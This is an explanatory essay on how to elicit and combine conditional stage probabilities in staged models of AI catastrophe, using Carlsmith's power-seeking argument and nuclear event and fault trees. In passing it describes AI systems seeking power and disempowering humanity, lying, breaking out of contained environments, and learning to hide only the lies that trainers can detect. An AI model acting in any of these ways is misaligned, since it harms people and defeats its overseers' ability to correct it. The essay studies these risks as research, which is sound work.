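# Correlated stage probabilities in models of AI catastrophe: how to elicit them, check the experts and correct the total

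## How staged models of AI catastrophe reach a number

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability of a catastrophe, such as human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability. Some people give a single figure for the final outcome, called a direct estimate. Others build a staged model, in which they list events that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, give each event a probability, and multiply the probabilities.

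Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right total only if each one is conditional on the earlier stages having happened, which is rather hard to ensure. When the stages tend to occur together and someone judges each on its own, the total comes out too low, sometimes by a large factor.

### The six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. The concern is that a capable system with faulty objectives may seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He limited the argument to advanced, planning and strategically aware (APS) systems. These beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy; make and carry out plans; and understand the world well enough to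 see what power would do for them.

His stages, which he calls premises, run as follows. The last column multiplies the credences (his subjective probabilities) one at a time.

| Premise, by 2070 | Assumes | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | nothing | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
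| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

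The conditions in the "Assumes" column strongly affect the estimates. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65% because he thinks serious failures after deployment are much more likely if premises 2 and 3 hold, since people are then probably building dangerous systems that someone will be tempted to use. For the fifth, he assumes a world that has already suffered the trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and has failed to heed earlier warnings. He writes that things look dire in that world, but he still gives humanity better than even odds of containing the problem.

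He asks readers to treat the numbers with caution. When he put in low-end and high-end credences, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day. Drawing credences at random from ranges narrowed the spread a little, but he warns that this method misses certain correlations.

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%. The note has no new credences for the individual premises, so a reader can't tell which of them changed. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would double the result, but so would many other changes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys the future of the human species. This is a direct estimate with no stages or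 2070 deadline, and it isn't limited to power-seeking systems, so it isn't exactly comparable to the earlier figures.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

In probability theory, an event is anything that either happens or doesn't. Suppose it snows on one winter night in ten, and the railway cancels the morning train after 60% of snowy nights and 2% of other nights. The probability of a cancellation given snow, 60%, is a conditional probability. A commuter who doesn't know whether it snowed needs the unconditional probability, which averages the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of night occurs: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 7.8%.

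Two events are independent when learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Snow and cancellations are dependent, because seeing snow in the garden raises the commuter's probability of a cancellation from 7.8% to 60%.

If it snows on 10% of nights and the train is cancelled on 60% of those nights, the chance of both snow and a cancellation is 6%. The train is cancelled on 7.8% of all nights, so multiplying the two unconditional probabilities gives 0.78%, about an eighth of the correct figure. If a replacement bus fails to come 50% of the time when snow has stopped the train, but only 5% of the time when something else has, the chance of snow, a cancellation and no bus is 6% × 50%, or 3%. The probability used for the bus must be conditional on both snow and a cancellation. One conditional only on a cancellation would be too low, because it would also average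 in nights when the train was cancelled for other reasons.

The general rule, known as the chain rule, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and it extends to any number of events. It is an identity, so it holds however strongly the events depend on each other. Nothing in it needs correcting for dependence so long as the numbers that go in are the conditional ones. With independent events the conditional and unconditional probabilities coincide, and only then can an analyst safely ignore the difference.

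Carlsmith gives his fourth premise a probability of 65% if the first three are true. If we assume for simplicity that each premise can come true only when all the earlier ones have, the fourth's unconditional probability on his figures is 13.5%, the running product in the last column of the table. Someone who multiplied all six unconditional probabilities in that column would get roughly one chance in 38,000 instead of one in 20. Probably nobody makes this mistake in full, but an expert who only partly imagines that the earlier stages have happened makes a milder version of it.

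Conditional and unconditional readings of a premise are easy to confuse because the wording is nearly the same. In his introduction, Carlsmith marks each premise with a vertical bar, the usual symbol for "given", followed by the numbers of the premises it assumes. His abstract lists the same six claims without the bars. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the argument and says in a footnote that he treats the premises as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith conditions each on the ones before. This doesn't affect Thorstad's argument against the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue power, because that argument doesn't multiply probabilities. But an expert who assigned probabilities to the premises as Thorstad lists them would be answering different questions from Carlsmith's, and multiplying the answers would be a mistake.

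In Carlsmith's own figures, the probability of premise 3, the alignment problem, depends on whether premise 2, strong incentives, holds. The long version of his argument assumes strong incentives and gives the alignment problem a 40% chance. His appendix shortens the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, where the 35% is for the alignment problem. He explains that the short version no longer assumes strong incentives, and that without them a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. If incentives are strong 80% of the time, the 40% and 35% figures imply that premise 3 has a 15% chance when incentives are weak.

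### Why analysts break a catastrophe into stages

The most obvious reason to split an AI takeover into stages is that there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, as insurers do with house fires. Splitting it up may produce questions that evidence can at least partly answer, such as how fast AI capabilities are growing or how governments responded to earlier technological accidents.

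Splitting the estimate into stages also shows where people disagree, which totals alone would not. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later revised to about 4% because he thought he had set premise 4 too low. He attributes most of the remaining gap with Carlsmith's estimate to his greater optimism about possible remedies. The newsletter also summarises a reply by Nate Soares, whose first disagreement is over timelines. He expects the relevant systems much sooner, which bears on premise 1.

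*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds reasons to quantify risk that matter more to a regulator or a developer. A quantified pathway shows at which step AI adds most to the danger, and so where a safeguard would do the most good. It also shows which missing measurement would help most. The paper warns against giving numbers extra weight because they look precise.

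Amateurs have also taken up the practice. An August 2026 forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (the P stands for probability), assigns probabilities to 11 claims and multiplies them to get 42%. The author then averages this with a much lower outside forecast, which gets 60% of the weight, to reach the figure in the title. A year earlier, the same author's product was 37.5% and the published figure was 3.38%. The stage probabilities had barely changed, and nearly all of the rise in the published figure came from how the author adjusted the product.

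The first drawback of decomposition is that errors compound. Six stages at 32% each multiply to about 0.1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%. These totals span Carlsmith's whole range, yet two reasonable people might well differ this much on a single stage, such as how hard alignment will be.

Carlsmith lists three further worries. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Critics call the general pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. Second, the total may depend on how many premises the author chooses, since people hesitate to write down very high probabilities and every extra factor below 100% lowers the product. Third, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.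 He therefore regards his 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to cover such routes.

None of this makes a direct estimate safer. A person who names one number for the whole catastrophe may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong, and Carlsmith points out that conjunctions are easy to miss in a short argument. He wrote a three-premise version partly to check whether the number of stages affected his estimate, and it also gives about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less concedes, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep the two answers consistent. They are still slightly inconsistent. The short version covers every case that the long one does and some others, so its probability can't be lower, but its premises multiply to 4.6% and those of the long version to 5.1%. The gap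 hardly matters at this level of precision, but it shows that even two decompositions by the same careful person can't be relied on to agree exactly.

### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers once faced the same gap in the evidence. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel meltdown. The risks therefore "had to be estimated, rather than measured". Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor who directed the study, planned to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and add them up. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the government adviser who met him in 1972 to discuss the plan was persuaded but troubled.

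Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and runs forward in time, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. In one path, the pipe might burst, the emergency cooling fail, the core melt and the containment building give way. The analyst multiplies the branch probabilities along each path, each conditional on the branches before it, and then adds the results for paths that end in the same harm. A fault tree runs backwards. It begins with an unwanted event, such as the emergency cooling failing to start, and traces the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present for the failure to happen, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

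The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3,000,000. Since a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, dividing the second figure by the first reverses the chain rule and gives a conditional probability of about one in 150 that a core melt would kill ten or more people within a short time.

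Dependence matters here too. Say a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood or the same botched repair, the figure rises to about one in 1,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the NRC's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) has separate guidance on modeling it.

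Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes the study's poor reception in a short piece also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found some of the calculations "indefensible", and objected that the summary used "soothing tones" and didn't reflect how uncertain the probabilities were. The Commission disowned the summary. The study's account of how a meltdown could happen held up better than the confidence of its headline numbers. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island partly confirmed that account. Small losses of coolant and operator error caused the accident, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

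In these terms Carlsmith's argument is a single path through an event tree, which also shows why his total is a lower bound. But Rasmussen's team could break a meltdown down into failures of pumps, pipes and valves, for which they had data. There is about as little data on Carlsmith's premises as on the catastrophe itself, so his decomposition replaces one judgement with six. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for AI systems used in open-ended settings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) links the same problem to the systems' adaptability to new contexts and their inscrutability, and proposes changes to the nuclear method to deal with it.

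Models of AI catastrophe have to rely on expert judgement where reactor risk models use failure data. Touzet and colleagues identify dependence between steps as one of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk, and find that published attempts tend to overlook it.

Getting a defensible total from a staged model therefore takes several steps, in order. The analyst first identifies which quantities are correlated, since these can be the stages of the scenario, the model's uncertain inputs, or the errors of experts who have read the same papers. The analyst then asks the experts questions that get them to assume the intended conditions, and chooses a model that can represent their answers. The next steps are to test whether the experts are calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and to combine the panel's answers by a stated rule. Recomputing the total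 to see how much it has changed is worthwhile only after these steps.

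## Identifying which correlation matters

People who say that a staged estimate ignores correlation may mean any of three things. The stages may tend to happen together, as snow and cancelled trains do. The analyst may be unsure of several stage probabilities for the same reason, so that if one is too low, the others probably are too. Or the experts who supplied the probabilities may share a mistake. Each can change the product, but under different conditions, and correcting for the wrong one can make the total less accurate.

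### Dependence between the stages

Carlsmith's premises depend on each other, since he thinks premise 4 is much more likely if premises 2 and 3 hold. The product of the stage probabilities needs correcting for this dependence only if those probabilities are unconditional. Conditional probabilities already account for it, so correcting for it would count it twice.

For two events, the correction is a short formula. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, take it from earlier work on loan defaults:

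P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two events, which is zero if they are independent. Suppose a reader decides that premises 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.3, and applies the formula to Carlsmith's 40% and 65%. The probability of both rises from 26% to 33%, and his total rises from 5.1% to 6.5%. This increase is spurious, because he gives 65% on the assumption that premise 3 holds. The calculation would be reasonable if 65% were the probability of premise 4 whether or not premise 3 held.

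### Shared uncertainty about the probabilities

Suppose a catastrophe has six stages, and an analyst thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In the dangerous world each stage has a 90% chance of happening, and in the safe world each has a 30% chance. Within either world the stages are independent. Each stage's average chance is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives a total of 4.7%. But all six stages happen 53.1% of the time in the dangerous world and 0.07% of the time in the safe one, so the true probability is the average of these, 26.6%, which is almost six times as high.

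The averages are misleading because each stage that happens is evidence that the world is the dangerous one. The second column of the table takes that evidence into account.

| Stage | Chance that the world is dangerous, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
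| 4 | 96.4% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

An expert who updates in this way will answer 60, 75, 84, 88, 89 and 90%, and the product of those answers needs no correction apart from rounding. An expert who answers 60% six times has given the right probability for each stage on its own, but the chain rule requires the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have occurred.

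So shared uncertainty about the probabilities looks like ordinary dependence between events to anyone who doesn't know which world they are in. In this example, any two stages have a correlation of 0.375, even though neither influences the other. A good conditional probability accounts for both the influence of earlier stages and the evidence they provide about which world we are in.

An analyst who leaves shared uncertainty out of the stage figures, as is common in simulations, needs to account for it separately. In a simulation, the analyst gives each stage probability a range, and a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws the values independently, some runs will combine 90% for one stage with 30% for the next, which happens in neither world. The average total is again 4.7%. The spread is wrong too, because a total of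 53% appears in one run in 64 instead of half of them. Carlsmith may have had this in mind when he warned that drawing credences at random misses certain correlations, though he doesn't say which ones.

A little algebra shows how much separate draws leave out. Let p be the probability of the first stage and q the probability of the second stage given the first. Both are uncertain, and E stands for the average over that uncertainty. Write p as E[p] + u and q as E[q] + v, where u and v are the distances of p and q from their averages. Multiplying out gives

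pq = E[p]E[q] + E[p]v + E[q]u + uv

Now take the average of both sides. Since u and v average zero, the two middle terms vanish. The average of uv is, by definition, the covariance of p and q, so

E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p,q)

The product of the averages is too low when the covariance is positive, meaning that p tends to be high in the same circumstances as q, and too high when the covariance is negative. In the two-world example, u and v are either both +0.3 or both −0.3, so the covariance is 0.09. Adding it to 0.6 × 0.6 gives 0.45, the running product in the second row of the table. Adding it to 0.6 × 0.75 would repeat the double counting error and give 0.54. The correction raises the total by 25% with two stages and by about 470% with six.

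Nuclear engineers call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises because analysts estimate the failure rates of similar parts from the same data, according to the NRC's 2013 draft *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments, such as the *Reactor Safety Study*). If the data make one pump look too reliable, they do the same for every pump of that type. Analysts who ignore this underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it, and can discard accident sequences that look too rare to matter. A companion report from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes the remedy, which is to draw one failure rate in each run of the simulation and use it for all pumps of that type.

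The effect is usually small for a whole reactor. EPRI reports that it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. Most of the accident sequences that dominate such a model don't require two similar parts to fail. The effect can be large for sequences that do, such as one in which several valves of the same kind rupture, and it grows with the uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose two parts share a failure rate whose 95th percentile is three times its median. If the rate follows the lognormal distribution that reactor analysts commonly use, the true average probability of both parts failing is about 1.6 times the product of their average failure probabilities. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the true average is about seven times that product.

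Carlsmith's argument resembles the valve accident more than the whole reactor, since it has a single path and every stage on it must happen. But a valve's failure rate might be wrong by a factor of ten, while a probability of 40% can be too low by a factor of at most 2.5. The effect for any pair of his six premises is therefore probably modest, although there are 15 pairs.

A model can contain both kinds of dependence at once. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call dependence between the events the lower level and dependence between their uncertain probabilities the upper level. The two-world stages are independent at the lower level, because within a given world the outcome of one stage doesn't change the probability of the next, and perfectly dependent at the upper level. They write that analysts generally assume independence at the upper level and that, as far as they know, the issue has had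 little attention. In their calculations, the assumption about upper-level dependence can matter as much as the correlation between the events.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models also treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so an analyst who underestimates the system at one step of an attack is likely to underestimate it at the other. But Jackson and colleagues don't recommend modelling every correlation. Five parameters make ten pairs and ten parameters make 45, and the extra estimates may be too uncertain to improve the model.

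### Errors that experts share

Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. He expects this to affect his thinking in ways that are hard to correct, and says he has tried, hazily, to allow for it in his numbers.

Suppose ten experts from one such circle all give 60% for a stage where the evidence supports 50%. Averaging their answers doesn't remove the error, and their agreement makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. If they make the same mistake at all six stages of a chain, the total roughly triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%. The errors partly cancel if the experts are too high on some stages and too low on others.

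Such errors change the product by making the stage probabilities wrong, which can happen even when the stages are independent. Neither the correlation formula nor the covariance term corrects this. Shared errors can push estimates in either direction. A circle of worried people may give figures that are too high, but a whole panel may give conditional probabilities that are too low if most people find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Shared error also means that ten experts provide less information than ten independent experts would, which affects how an analyst should pool their answers.

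### Limits on the total when the dependence is unknown

Suppose an analyst has only unconditional stage probabilities and knows nothing about how the stages depend on each other. There are still limits on the total. The chance that all the stages happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. For the lower limit, add up each stage's chance of *not* happening. If these sum to less than 100%, then even if no two failures ever coincide, some probability is left over for the case where every stage happens. In symbols, for n stages,

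max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who published them in 1935. The stage probabilities alone do not imply a narrower range.

Carlsmith meant his six credences to be conditional, and multiplying them gives a total of 5.1%. If someone misreads them as unconditional, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, and would be 5.1% if the premises were independent. The upper limit is the smallest of the six credences. The lower limit is zero because the premises' chances of failure (35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5%) sum to 215%, so it is possible for at least one premise to fail in every case.

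The bounds also restrict the correlation. In an example from Miralles-Dolz and colleagues, two events have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and putting a correlation of −1 into the formula gives an impossible joint probability of −12.3%. Their correlation has to lie between about −0.33 and 0.76. For two events at 40% and 65%, the correlation can't exceed 0.6, so an expert's guess of 0.8 would be impossible.

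Stage probabilities and pairwise correlations fully determine the joint distribution of two events, but not of three or more. In the two-world example, six stages averaged 60%, with a correlation of 0.375 between each pair, and the total was 26.6%. Other models with the same averages and correlations give different totals. If there is a 20% chance that none of the stages can happen, and each otherwise has an independent 75% chance, the total is 14.2%. If there is a 36% chance that every stage is certain, and each otherwise has an independent 37.5% chance, the total is 36.2%. An analyst who specifies only the probabilities and pairwise correlations leaves the rest of the joint distribution to the choice of copula, the function that joins the separate distributions into one.

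Assuming that failures are independent can make a risk estimate look much more certain than it is. In an engineering example, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues analysed a fault tree for a pressure tank, using a range for each component's failure probability. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails is between 3.0 and 4.1 in 100,000. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000. In a second version, they replaced some of the ranges with distributions and calculated the probability that the system met a target of one failure in 10,000. That probability was at least 97% under independence, but could be anything from 0 to 100% with no assumption about dependence.

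### All of the stages, or any of the pathways

Positive dependence makes it more likely that all of several events happen and less likely that at least one does. This matters because a risk model often has several pathways to the same harm, any one of which is enough to cause it.

Say there are three pathways, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If they always coincide, perhaps because a single flaw opens all three, it is only 5%. The chance that all three happen moves the other way, from about 0.01% to 5%. For two events the reason is easy to see from the identity

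P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If each event's probability stays the same, more overlap between the events lowers the probability that at least one of them happens.

Carlsmith notes that as more organisations become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is careless or overconfident. But he adds that the safety of their systems may be correlated, partly because the difficulty of alignment affects them all. With ten developers, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% if they are independent and 5% if they all succeed or fail together. However, if ten developers' systems fail at once, people will probably find them harder to contain than one developer's, so the correlation that lowers the chance of any failure may raise the chance that failure leads to disempowerment.

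The rule for "at least one" also applies to the chance of avoiding a staged catastrophe, because the catastrophe is avoided if at least one stage fails to occur. In the two-world example that chance is 73.4%, whereas multiplying the average stage probabilities implies 95.3%.

### When one stage makes the next less likely

Dependence can also be negative. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if an AI system causes serious public damage and governments then fail to restrain such systems. The chance of the damage is 50%. Governments fail 60% of the time if there has been no damage, but only 30% of the time if there has, because the damage frightens them into acting. Overall, they fail 45% of the time. The usual mistake of multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 22.5%, which is too high. The correct total is 50% × 30%, or 15%.

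Carlsmith considers whether real warnings would work like this. He expects weaker AI systems to misbehave (for example, by lying or breaking out of a contained environment) in ways that people notice and correct, and he calls such incidents warning shots. Bad ones could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the US. He also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic.

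But he thinks it is too optimistic to rely on this. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may settle for a superficial fix. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings may become rarer while the danger remains. Some developers may also continue anyway, which puts pressure on the cautious ones to follow. He compares this to climate change, where scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and the problem is still getting worse.

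These considerations affect his probabilities for both premise 4 and premise 5. The prospect of warnings lowers his credence in premise 4, because a trillion dollars of damage requires that people didn't respond adequately to earlier incidents. If premise 4 holds, though, that failure to respond is evidence that the world is bad at correcting its mistakes, which makes premise 5, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, more likely. The damage may also provoke a reaction that makes premise 5 less likely. A conditional probability for premise 5 has to include both effects.

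An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose the world is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive, and the trillion dollars of damage has a 30% chance in a responsive world and a 90% chance in an unresponsive one. If nobody reacted to the damage, it would grow into disempowerment 20% of the time in a responsive world and 60% of the time in an unresponsive one, which averages 40%. Learning that the damage has happened raises the chance that the world is unresponsive from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 50%. If the shock of the damage then cuts the chance of disempowerment by a fifth in both worlds, the average returns to 40%. A stronger reaction would make the net dependence negative, and a weaker one would leave it positive.

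The likely strength of the reaction depends partly on how fast AI improves. Carlsmith argues that rapid improvement leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them. Rapid improvement does much less to weaken the evidence that earlier warnings went unheeded. Negative dependence between these two premises is therefore most plausible if progress is gradual. An expert who expects a sudden jump in capabilities should probably treat the trillion dollars of damage as making disempowerment more likely.

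## Asking for conditional stage probabilities

If an analyst asks an expert how likely it is that AI systems will cause over a trillion dollars of damage, the expert has to guess whether to assume that the earlier stages have happened, and the analyst can't tell from the answer what the expert assumed. Adding "given that the earlier stages have happened" removes this ambiguity. But it doesn't make the expert work out what such a world would be like, and an expert who skips this may give the same number as before.

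### The questions

Each stage needs a definition precise enough that someone looking back could say whether it happened. Carlsmith's premise 4 comes close because it specifies a deadline and an amount of damage. Premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, is too vague, and two readers later argued about it online. One gave it about 90%, and the other offered to bet that this was too low, because spending over $1 billion a year towards the goal should count as a strong incentive. The first had meant something much larger, and only when such systems become feasible. They probably agreed about the world but were answering different questions. The argument had begun with someone else's paraphrase, which described Carlsmith's 80% as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

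Once the definitions are settled, the analyst describes the world in which the earlier stages have happened, and asks for a number only at the end. For premise 5, the expert might read: "It is 2060. Companies can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. Safe ones have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems have sought power in ways nobody intended, and have caused over a trillion dollars of damage." The questions could then be:

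1. Describe two different ways in which the world could have reached this point.
2. What would you now believe about alignment, governments and the speed of AI progress that you don't believe today?
3. Who expected this to happen, and what do they expect next?
4. Out of 100 worlds like this one, in how many do AI systems disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070?

A conditional probability averages over every way the earlier stages could have happened, but an expert may have only one in mind. Experts therefore start the list by giving two. In the second question, they give the evidence that the earlier stages provide, as in the two-world example.

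The analyst should also ask for a direct estimate of the probability of the final catastrophe, separately from the stages and preferably on another day. Half the panel can give it before the stage probabilities and half after. An expert who has just multiplied six numbers may repeat the product, and one who starts with a total may choose stage probabilities whose product matches it. If the two halves give noticeably different direct estimates, the order is probably affecting the answers.

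### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to the Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to one in 64. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

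Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to argue against the whole method. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sees three faults in the usual staged estimate:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know better don't update far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
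- They prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

He thinks Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 when judging the last two stages, rather than a Trump who had just won four times in a row.

The 2% figure is weak evidence for this, because events with a 2% chance do happen. Arbital also grants that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. Silver later wrote in his post-mortem that the starting probability should have been 10–12%, a claim Sam Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Trump's nomination was five to six times as likely on that figure as on 2%, so it favours the higher figure, but a single event can't settle the matter. Wang also agrees with Silver that Silver had no real statistical model, which suggests that the 50% figures were only rough guesses.

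The comparison between 25% and 75% is more informative because it concerns only the last two stages, but it is slightly unfair to Silver. By March, bettors knew by what margins Trump had passed the first four stages and which rivals remained. In August, Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might pass those stages, including narrow ones that would have left him weak. The correct conditional probability in August could therefore have been below 75%, although it is hard to see how it could have been as low as 25%.

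If 11% was the right total and 75% the right figure for the last two stages together, the first four should have averaged about 62% and the last two about 87%. Silver's total would then have been too low partly because he was too pessimistic about the early stages, which has nothing to do with conditioning. He did revise his estimate as events unfolded. Fortune (2016) reported that in early January he gave Trump 12 or 13%. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and four at 50% each would have given 6%. Either he had raised the later stages or he was no longer using the stages to make his estimate.

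The stages on the list were also poorly defined. Arbital points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. If the fifth stage had meant winning a majority of the delegates, the sixth would have been close to certain given the fifth, and an estimate of 50% would have looked strange.

### Supposing and learning

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested something close to Yudkowsky's claim that people don't update far enough on things they only imagine. They asked Princeton undergraduates about swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. Twenty students watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then gave the probability of the same result in a second state. Another 20 answered the same questions but only supposed the first result. A third group of 20 gave probabilities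 for the second state without hearing about a first.

The average answer was 64% among students who had learned the first result, 53% among those who supposed it, and 51% among those with no first result. Supposing the result raised the average by two points, which could easily be chance, while learning it raised the average by 13. The two states actually went the same way in 60% of the pairs. Students who supposed the result also forecast less accurately. Their average squared error was 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, compared with 0.18 for those who had learned it.

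If experts did this on a staged model, the effect on the total would be large. In the two-world example, the correct answers rise from 60% to 90% and give a total of 26.6%. An expert who starts at 60% and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants gets 12%, and one who moves 15% as far gets 6.3%. The students who supposed moved roughly 15% as far as those who learned.

The experiment used small groups of students answering quickly about one past election, and experts who have thought about a subject for years may do better. It also didn't test whether describing the imagined world first, as the procedure above requires, narrows the gap. That seems likely to help, since Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who supposed the result may have been unable to simulate believing it.

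In 2023 a forum writer suggested that even careful experts might get conditional probabilities wrong because people judge many different stages using the same few broad assumptions. Someone who doubts that technology advances in sudden jumps will probably give low answers both for the alignment problem and for the final disempowerment of humanity. If asked to suppose that the alignment problem is real, they accept that one fact but keep the assumption that made it look unlikely. People who are making the estimate because someone disagrees with them face another difficulty. Each stage that happens is evidence for the other side's worldview, but they may not understand that worldview well enough to use it to predict the next stage. The writer compares them to an investor who bets against the market on a different share each day and loses three days in a row. The investor should hesitate on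 the fourth day, even without knowing why the market was right.

The writer also observes that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high probability at one stage tended to give high ones at others, but warns that this evidence deserves almost no trust. It would be weak even with more reviewers, because people with different worldviews would produce the same pattern even if they all conditioned perfectly on the earlier stages.

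The argument does suggest a practical remedy, which is to ask about the rival view explicitly. Suppose an expert gives each of three stages a 30% chance, but allows a 20% chance that a rival who gives each 90% is right. Before anything happens, the expert's probability for the third stage is 42%. The first two stages are nine times as likely on the rival's view (81% against 9%), so if both happen, the chance that the rival is right rises from 20% to 69%. The expert should then give the third stage 72%. The third question in the list above is meant to prompt this calculation. When Soares (2021) criticised Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggested a similar question: how likely is it that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think catastrophe much more likely than he does, are right?

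### Answers near the middle of the scale

Soares's main complaint about the method is that people try to look reasonably uncertain at each step. If they answer about 50% each time, n stages give a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six stages give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and worries that it mostly reflects the format.

This problem can arise even when the answers are well above 50%. Suppose a claim that deserves 90% is split into 24 parts. Someone who gives each part 95% ends up with 29%, and would need to give each part 99.6% to reach 90%. Few people are comfortable writing down 99.6%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so being cautious at every stage can lead them to a total that is far too low.

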